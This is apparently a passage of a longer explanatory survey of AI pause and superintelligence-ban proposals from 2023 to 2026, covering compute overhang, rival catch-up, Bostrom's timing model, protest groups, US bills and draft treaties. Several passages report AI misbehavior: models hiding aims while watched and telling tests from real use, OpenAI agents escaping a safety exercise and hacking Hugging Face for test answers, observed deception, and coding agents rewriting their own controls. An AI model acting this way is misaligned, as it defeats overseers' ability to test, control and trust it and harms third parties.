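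Manheim concluded afterward that they disagreed mostly about predictions, especially how hard alignment would be, and much less about values. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose argued that alignment was going well, partly because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She expected training to remove any secret plan to harm people, because such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings. Her critics answered that a model with hidden aims could earn the same ratings by behaving well while people had power over it. Models have since become better at telling tests from real use. This makes good behavior in tests less reassuring than it was in 2023, though it doesn't prove that models have hidden aims.

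### Overhang

Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden leaps in ability. When progress is gradual, people can use a well-tested system to help check a slightly stronger one, and they have time to correct mistakes. She expected a pause to make a leap more likely, because most proposals would have stopped developers from training new models while chips kept improving.

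If governments pause training but companies keep adding chips at the same rate, the first model trained after the pause could use far more compute than the last one before it. The compute used in the largest training run has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers who start at 10²⁶ FLOP would normally reach 4 × 10²⁶ after one year and 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two. After a two-year pause, they could go straight from the first figure to the last, a 16-fold increase, with no intermediate model for anyone to learn from.

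Better algorithms would add to the jump. If they double training efficiency every eight months, as Epoch AI has estimated, efficiency would rise eightfold in two years.

| What stops for two years | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 16-fold | 8-fold | 128-fold |
| Training and chip production | None | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Training, chip production and research on algorithms | None | None | None |

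At these rates an ordinary year brings an 11-fold gain, and the jump would be smaller than that if chip production stopped too.

The 128-fold figure is probably too high. Companies that could not train new models would have less reason to buy chips, and researchers need large experiments to test new algorithms. The world's total computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about sevenfold over two years at that rate. A 16-fold increase would therefore require developers to devote a larger share of their chips to a single run.

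Even the full jump would only bring AI to about where it would have been without the pause. The world would have gained two years to prepare but lost experience with the models in between. Whether that is better depends largely on how the pause ends. Finke assumes that governments would raise a limit on compute gradually. If they allowed a fourfold increase when the pause ended and another every six months, the largest runs would return to the old trend after one year, and developers could study two intermediate models on the way.

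Elmore also favored scheduled increases, along with tighter control of chip production. Belrose doubted that politicians would keep to a schedule. She expected that once countries outside the pause began to catch up, the participating countries would want to lift it all at once. She also pointed out that cheaper chips would make existing models more capable even if training stopped.

### Rivals who keep going

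If the United States paused alone, it would soon lose its lead over China. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

If Chinese developers kept up their pace during a two-year American pause, they would catch up after about seven months and be about 17 months ahead when the pause ended. They might well slow down, since China has added far less computing capacity than the United States. But even at half their present speed, they would catch up in about 14 months.

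This is a strong argument against a long pause by one country, though it is weaker if AI is very dangerous, because a lead is worth little to a country that loses control of what it builds. It also doesn't apply to the worldwide pause that Elmore wanted. Belrose thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, because any country could gain wealth and military power by refusing to join or by cheating, and governments would never all agree on how hard alignment is. When a commenter defended a national pause as a stopgap until countries could agree on stronger rules, Belrose asked whether the national pause would be worse than no pause if they never agreed.

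Manheim replied that treaties often do some good even when they fall short. He cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals, and the agreements that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, because cloning and the banned chemicals offered no great military advantage. Their history supports both sides, since treaties helped limit the number of nuclear states but did not stop the great powers from building large arsenals. Manheim came to think that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued.

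Another answer is to pause only while the lead lasts. Alexander imagined the West on the verge of dangerous AI, with China two years behind. The West could stop for almost two years, use the time to work on safety and still finish first. With the lead Finke describes, the pause could last only about seven months.

Elmore objected to waiting until the last moment because nobody knows where the danger begins, a single violation at that point could produce a superintelligence, and campaigners cannot predict how long it will take to win support for a pause. But Nick Bostrom warned in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that if a pause comes too early, or no catastrophe follows the warnings, people may not listen the next time. Experience so far favors Elmore on this point, because calls for restraint had far more powerful supporters by 2026 even though companies had ignored the 2023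 letter and no catastrophe had followed.

### Work that moves elsewhere

A pause might also change who does the work. Belrose expected illegal laboratories to open in the countries that paused and to rent computers in countries that did not. The least cautious researchers would take remote jobs with foreign companies, and legal companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Bostrom added that governments might exempt national security work, which would move AI development from civilian companies to military programs with less public oversight.

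American export controls already provide some evidence that determined developers will move work abroad to avoid restrictions, and that regulators can follow them, but slowly. Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips rented them abroad, and the United States took about four years to restrict such rentals.

Very large training runs are harder to move. Finke reports that the fastest any frontier data center has been built so far is about four months, and that the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. A country outside an agreement would therefore need months to build a site even if it already had the chips, which would give the agreement's members some time to respond.

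AI work displaced by a pause would probably be slower, but it could still leave the world worse off if the people doing it were reckless enough. For example, if danger is proportional to the amount of work, a pause that lets a quarter of the work continue increases the danger only if that work becomes more than four times as risky as before. Nobody has measured how much work would continue or how much riskier it would be, but both depend on how many countries join and whether the rules cover their armed forces.

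### A pause that never ends

Barnett worried that a pause might succeed and then become permanent. He saw a 10 to 50 percent chance that open-ended legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on some genetic experiments, but the nuclear powers turned a 1958 moratorium on testing into a treaty with no end date. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

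AI could follow the same course if governments demanded a proof of safety that nobody knows how to give. Bostrom suggested this could also happen if the people in charge keep deciding "not today". Leaders who are neither very old nor very sick have time to wait, and their successors may feel the same way. The law could make this worse because, as Finke explains, a treaty without exit terms generally continues unless all its members agree to end it. A treaty with an expiry date continues only if its members agree to extend it.

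A long pause would also need increasingly intrusive enforcement as training became cheaper. Barnett thought that developers might eventually train human-level AI with only about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023. He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. Belrose thought the risk of permanent tyranny was reason enough to oppose even a global pause that worked.

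Alexander thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship. Treaties usually fail because countries refuse to sign or the terms don't work, and he expected voters to abandon a ban on AI once it affected their laptops. When he entered drastic limits on computing into an online forecasting tool, the predicted arrival of transformative AI moved only from 2040 to 2070. But he noted that California had nearly stopped building houses without becoming a police state, so ordinary bureaucracy can hold something back for a long time.

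Alexander still feared a very long delay, because he thought that without AI there was at least a 50 percent chance of extinction or severe social decline within a century. He put the chance of AI destroying the world lower, at about 20 percent, and therefore favored short, carefully timed pauses.

A single pause cannot both collapse because of cheating and last forever, so the two dangers should not be added together. Governments do have to trade one against the other to some extent, because stricter enforcement makes cheating harder but also makes a permanent ban easier to maintain.

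### The cost of delay

Bostrom's working paper estimates how much even a perfectly enforced pause would harm people who are already alive. This is the person-affecting view, which he had distinguished from utilitarianism in 2003. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might save most of them by curing disease and aging. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

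He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to another 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives people longer lives on average when

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any chance of extinction below about 97 percent.

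Most supporters of a pause want to build superintelligence eventually, so the more useful question is how long to wait. In Bostrom's model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. The best time to launch is when the chance of extinction has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

Here *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10 percent each year, *r* is 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 percent. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower the chance of extinction by about two percentage points, but about 2 percent of people would die that year of other causes whom a launch would have saved, so waiting no longer helps.

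If the risk starts at 20 percent, it reaches that level in about eight months. From 50 percent it takes 9.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
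| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Many of these waits are much longer than the six months in the 2023 letter. Someone who accepts Bostrom's assumptions and thinks AI is quite dangerous should therefore support a pause of several years, provided that safety researchers use the time well.

The recommendation to launch with an 18.6 percent chance of killing everyone is still startling, and it depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would allow a risk of 6.4 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait would rise from eight months to almost 11 years. Bostrom also concedes that much longer waits could make sense if other medical research were about to slow aging dramatically, but he does not estimate how likely that is.

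The newer calculation's largest omission is future generations. Bostrom wrote in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue that the person-affecting view was correct. On the utilitarian view in his 2003 paper, one percentage point of extra safety could be worth millions of years of delay. Defenders of the newer calculation can reply that governments mostly serve people alive now. Living people's interests also differ, since the old and the sick lose more by waiting than the young and healthy do.

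Lost wealth is a weaker reason to hurry than lost lives. Bostrom cites work by the economist Chad Jones on how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer, and it is much higher if AI also extends life.

Bostrom advises moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing before deploying it widely, because researchers could learn most from the finished system. In one of his examples, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50 percent. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives, at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, by 25 percent over the following year, and slowly after that. With these rates, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. But Bostrom chose the rates for illustration, and the case for hurrying first depends on the rapid safety progress he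 assumes once AGI arrives. If researchers could not make the finished system safe that quickly, hurrying would have reduced their time to prepare for AGI with little benefit.

### One company, one country or everyone

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leader is only a few months ahead, which might allow time for the first burst of safety research in his example but not for the valuable year after it. A government can impose a longer pause, but with more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military exemptions. An international ban deals best with rivals but is the hardest to end, because development would not be continuing anywhere else.

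| Objection | One company pauses | One country pauses | All leading countries pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhang | Small, because the pause is short | Grows with the length of the pause | Large unless chip production also stops |
| Rivals | Competitors catch up within months | Foreign developers catch up within about a year | Applies only to cheats and countries that stay out |
| Displacement | Staff and customers can go to competitors | Work moves abroad or into exempt military programs | Work moves to secret sites or nonmembers |
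| Lock-in | Very unlikely | Possible, though foreign progress creates pressure to resume | Most serious |
| Cost of delay | Small, because others continue | Partial, because others continue | Full |

Bostrom also describes a more limited agreement for a time when American and Chinese projects are level and close to dangerous AI. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centers were idle. Neither would have to give up its position, and an end date would make a permanent ban less likely. But unless they also limited chip production, both would end the pause with more computing power than they had at the start.

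## Protest groups, public statements and bills to stop superintelligence, 2023–2026

While researchers argued about whether a pause would help, other people began campaigning for one. They held their first protests within weeks of the 2023 pause letter. By the fall of 2026, members of the US Congress had introduced one bill to stop construction of AI data centers and another to ban superintelligence.

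### Three groups with different demands

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The group wants an international treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe and under democratic control. It keeps its protests legal. In June 2025 about 60 supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about new models. Two months later, 60 British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter making the same complaint.

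ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in London in 2023, mostly lobbies politicians. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence but let companies keep developing more specialized AI. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign, but the statement they supported asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is a much smaller commitment than a ban.

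Activists who favored civil disobedience founded Stop AI in the San Francisco area in 2024. They want a permanent ban and have repeatedly blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices to get arrested. Some planned to argue in court that a blockade was justified because it might prevent human extinction.

| Group | What it wants to stop | When development could resume | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
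| PauseAI | Training of the most powerful general AI | Once it is shown to be safe and under democratic control | Legal protests, letters, lobbying |
| ControlAI | Superintelligence | After at least 20 years, in its 2024 plan | Lobbying |
| Stop AI | AGI and superintelligence | Never | Blockades and other civil disobedience |

PauseAI's demand would affect the leading companies immediately. ControlAI's would let them keep improving their models until they came close to superintelligence. That makes it easier for a politician to support, but someone would have to recognize the limit before a company crossed it.

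### Hunger strikes and violence

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Michaël Trazzi started another outside Google DeepMind in London. He asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer agreed to stop. Neither company met the protesters' demands. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike changed his mind.

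People linked to the protest groups have been accused of threats and violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a reported threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. The group said it had expelled him for assaulting another member and had warned the police that he might be dangerous. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Nobody was hurt. The suspect had posted in PauseAI's online chat, and the group condemned the attack.

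Both groups reject violence, and the acts of two men are weak evidence about thousands of supporters. But campaigners who tell people that a company may soon kill everyone have to expect that a few of them will consider violence justified. Critics blamed the movement's language for the attack on Altman's house. Its defenders answered that a warning can be true even if it frightens people.

### A book that argued for a permanent stop

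Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became a bestseller and took Yudkowsky's case for a worldwide shutdown to a much larger audience.

They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until it behaves well in training, without designing its goals, and that nobody knows what it will pursue once it has more options. They compare this to evolution, which gave humans a taste for energy-rich food, after which humans invented sweeteners with no calories. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would be able to defeat them.

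In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would need about a century to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the limit leaves a very large margin of safety. The limit would also bring many universities and small companies under inspection.

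The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was weak, because developers can test a model, find what went wrong and retrain it, while evolution had no plan and could not correct itself this way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems too weak to deceive or resist their developers. The disagreement is hard to settle with existing models, because both sides expect such corrections to work on them. The book's near certainty therefore depends on a sudden or undetectable change at some point between today's systems and a superintelligence.

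### From a prohibition to a slowdown

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement proposed a less strict prohibition than the book did, since it could end once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. More than 100,000 others also signed.

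The statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or which countries' citizens have to approve. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, complained that nobody could turn such a vague demand into policy. The vagueness also explains its broad support, because people who think superintelligence could be safe in five years and people who never want it could both sign.

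*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) extended this alliance to organizations in March. Its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, along with PauseAI and ControlAI. It repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence but also covers children's safety, jobs and the power of large companies, so an organization's endorsement does not show which issue it cares about most.

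That fall, a group of online video creators asked their audiences to sign a milder pledge. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", with governments tracking AI chips and a watchdog modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The creators have more than 300 million subscribers combined, although many people subscribe to several channels and few will have read the pledge. One creator signed because AI models had escaped from a test and hacked a company, another to protect the environment, and a third to fight misinformation.

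### The data center moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on March 25, 2026, that combined many of the same concerns. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips usually need.

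The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met seven conditions and expressly ended it. The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains. New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would have to create union jobs and get the consent of nearby communities. Only the requirement for federal approval has much to do with AI escaping human control, so even if Congress solved the safety problem, it would still have to pass laws on the other six conditions before construction could resume.

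The bill would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model in an existing data center. Even 20 megawatts can power about 14,000 H100s, which could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in roughly three weeks. But the bill would freeze the growth of American computing capacity, avoiding much of the overhang that builds up when only training stops. It would also forbid exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws, which now means nearly all of them. This answers the objection that data centers would move abroad, but it would end most of the chip industry's foreign sales.

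The Senate referred S. 4214 to the Commerce Committee on the day the bill was introduced, and Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on it since then.

### What voters object to

Local governments have been much more willing to act. By March 2026, more than 100 communities had imposed moratoriums on data centers and 12 states were considering their own, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). In the November 2026 elections, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in ten states, with a similar result.

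These votes are poor evidence of support for stopping superintelligence. Opponents of the projects mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can still oppose a noisy data center nearby, and blocking it does little for a resident who fears extinction if the company builds in the next county instead. In a Gallup poll that Giella cites, 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their own area, but this measures opposition to living near a data center more than opposition to AI.

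Polls that ask about the technology itself are more useful:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, fall 2025 | When should companies develop superhuman AI? | 64 percent said never, or not until it is proven safe; 5 percent said as quickly as possible |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68 percent in favor |
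| Politico, late 2026 | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two in three said at least "moderate" |

Fear of AI seems to have grown since April 2023, when very few Americans in a Rethink Priorities poll chose it as the most likely cause of human extinction. But respondents to that poll had to pick one cause from a list, while Politico asked about AI alone, so comparing the two exaggerates the change. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition and Data for Progress is a progressive polling firm, which is a reason to read their questions carefully. None of the three results shows what people would give up for a ban.

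### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the attack on September 3, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill aimed at AI itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that British legislators also had a bill.

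Sanders and Casar published the full text on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI, defined as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

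Under the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve a company that did so. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares these penalties to the ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act instead relies on fines of up to 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

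The condition for ending the pause is easy to check, but it depends on the government's progress rather than the level of danger. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. The bill pauses training but not chip production, so overhang would build up unless Congress also passed the data center moratorium.

### Would the ban cover existing models?

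*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 3 summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to the usual definition of AGI. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. If he was right, a law using the summary's definition could have permanently banned a product already on sale.

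The later text is narrower. As Stan describes it, a system qualifies only if it beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Ganglani (2026) argues in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no existing model qualifies, because even the best fail at tasks a competent intern can do.

Failing at some easy tasks does not show that a model falls short of humans in most domains, since by late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. Whether a model exceeds human performance depends on which humans and which tasks a court chooses. Current models would probably outperform an average adult answering written questions on law, medicine, programming and foreign languages, but probably not the best specialist in each field doing a whole job over several months. A prosecutor could argue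 for the first standard and a company's lawyers for the second.

The other half of the definition describes the danger people actually fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. A regulator would have to infer this from weaker evidence.

The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Several companies had already said in 2025 that they could not rule out this weapons ability in new models. Researchers have observed deception in tests, and coding agents can rewrite much of the software that controls them. Taken literally, this part of the bill might ban most existing frontier models, which would make the definition of superintelligence almost irrelevant.

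Only the compute threshold gives a clear result. By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4 is above it and DeepSeek-R1 is below it, although R1 is better at mathematics. S. 2938, an earlier Senate bill in Congress Docket's records, set the threshold for advanced AI ten times as high.

### Opponents and prospects

President Trump rejects the premise of both Sanders bills. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". His administration also opposes a new regulator. Forkast reports that, at a meeting his officials hosted that month, all G20 members endorsed principles advising governments to use existing agencies for AI instead of creating new ones.

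Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department and the State Department to seek such an agreement, but American developers would have to stop first. Parts of the industry are also spending heavily to oppose much milder rules. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, began in 2025 with more than $100 million.

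Some allies had reservations about Sanders and Casar's bill, which specified a department, a threshold and prison terms. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had endorsed the Pro-Human declaration in March, praised the two for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". On the day they announced the bill, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would only create voluntary standards for AI agents, according to Common Dreams.

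Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". According to the same article, the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on less sweeping rules.

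On December 1 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and again asked it to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on January 3, 2027, so he and his allies will probably have to reintroduce both proposals. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives also want Democrats who run for president in 2028 to make the ban a priority.

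## Draft treaties for an international halt, 2025–2026

The bills in Congress would bind American developers first. Stopping their foreign rivals too would require an agreement between governments, and several researchers have tried to draft one since late 2025.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at Yudkowsky's institute published a draft treaty of 15 articles with a commentary on each. The treaty would ban superintelligence until people can build it safely, which may take decades, but let countries keep using existing AI.

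An Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only when both agreed. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections. In an emergency, the body could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which few governments recognize as a state, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

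The rules on training depend on the amount of compute:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval, and may use only listed methods |
| Anything smaller | Unrestricted |

The top limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. The second limit is meant to prevent large improvements to models that people have already downloaded. For runs that need approval, developers would show their code and data to American and Chinese inspectors, and either country could refuse to approve the run.

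Within 120 days, every country would have to register all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and place them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Inspectors would use cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work to check what the chips were doing. They could also require connections between chips that were fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory, and members could not sell any to countries outside the agreement.

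The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise make the limits on chips ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. They estimate that 16 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. After three years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could produce a model that would once have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 took. The treaty would ban work on better general training methods, on training across scattered sites and on faster AI chips. It would also ban funding, publishing or teaching this work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

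Members would first impose sanctions on any country that pursued superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. If sanctions failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. The other members would promise not to retaliate for a justified attack. A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

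### Where the draft could fail

The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. Chip controls do not address this possibility, which McGinnis raised in his objection about garages.

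The ban would also be intrusive. Governments would monitor the jobs of people who had broken no law and place auditors in some of their workplaces. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against *The Progressive*, in 1979. A gentler precedent is the center that governments set up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work.

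Inspections would expose secrets too. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, so a French company seeking approval for a training run would have to reveal its code to two foreign governments. Military and intelligence data centers would get lighter inspections, but a rival would most want to see those sites.

Cheating by the two leading members is a more serious problem. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council approved the inspection. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. In practice, each would have to rely on its own spies and the threat of force.

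Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100s, but may find it quite difficult to locate fewer than 100 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, sixteen chips would take two years to exceed the limit on new models but only about ten weeks to exceed the limit on improving old ones, so the second limit is much easier to violate in secret.

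One of the draft's main assumptions has also become less plausible. The draft concentrates on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. If the far stronger models of late 2026 can make AI training much more efficient, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive and might be impossible.

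Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, investors would lose money, and everyone would forgo some of AI's benefits. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the treaty could resume AI development quickly. Destroying the chips would give other countries more warning, perhaps a decade, but would end the safe uses of AI that the draft tries to protect. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction too high. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign.

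### Plan A and the problem of ending a halt

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) made a less strict proposal in *AI 2040*. Their "Plan A" is a detailed scenario of how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which they present as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the two countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and wanted the benefits of AI without the risks.

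The group also considered a complete and permanent pause, which it calls Plan S. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, it rejected Plan S because the pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps restarting the race in worse political conditions, and because the risk of someone secretly building superintelligence would grow the longer the pause lasted. Both are good reasons to plan for the end of a halt, but they also apply, less strongly, to a five-year pause.

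Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, takes the opposite approach to research from the institute's draft. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders. Openness would make secret work on safety-critical systems easier to notice and keep any one company from gaining too much power, but it would also give anyone who cheated the best available algorithms. A ban on research would keep dangerous knowledge scarce only if governments could enforce it.

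Another weakness is that Plan A's 2029 agreement could come too late, since the AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. The group says it chose the dates to make the scenario concrete and would like to see something like Plan A soon. Pausing at the level of top human experts would also require inspectors to control what very capable models do, not only what developers train.

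Finke's July 2026 paper focuses on the end of an agreement. His five-year limit draws on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments agreed to study the problem first and set binding limits later. Finke would set the limits first because AI moves much faster.

| | Institute's draft | Plan A | Finke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | As soon as possible | Agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 | When governments sign |
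| Research on algorithms | Mostly banned | Public | Not restricted |
| End | When the council agrees that AI is safe enough, possibly after decades | 2040 | After five years, or seven with an extension |

Finke reviews possible conditions for relaxing the limits but leaves the choice for later, because each has problems. Governments could wait for a mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, but many developers think such proofs are out of reach. They could hire testers to try to make a system produce harmful output. In one such effort, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of work, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments could also wait for a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause one.

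The two written proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, which would let members respond if an outsider began to catch up. The institute's draft attaches such serious consequences to leaving that few governments would try it openly. That protects the treaty from a sudden exit but gives governments a reason not to join.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan offers his November 2026 model of two rivals as a test that Plan A and similar agreements must pass. In his example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's discoveries, and copying at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

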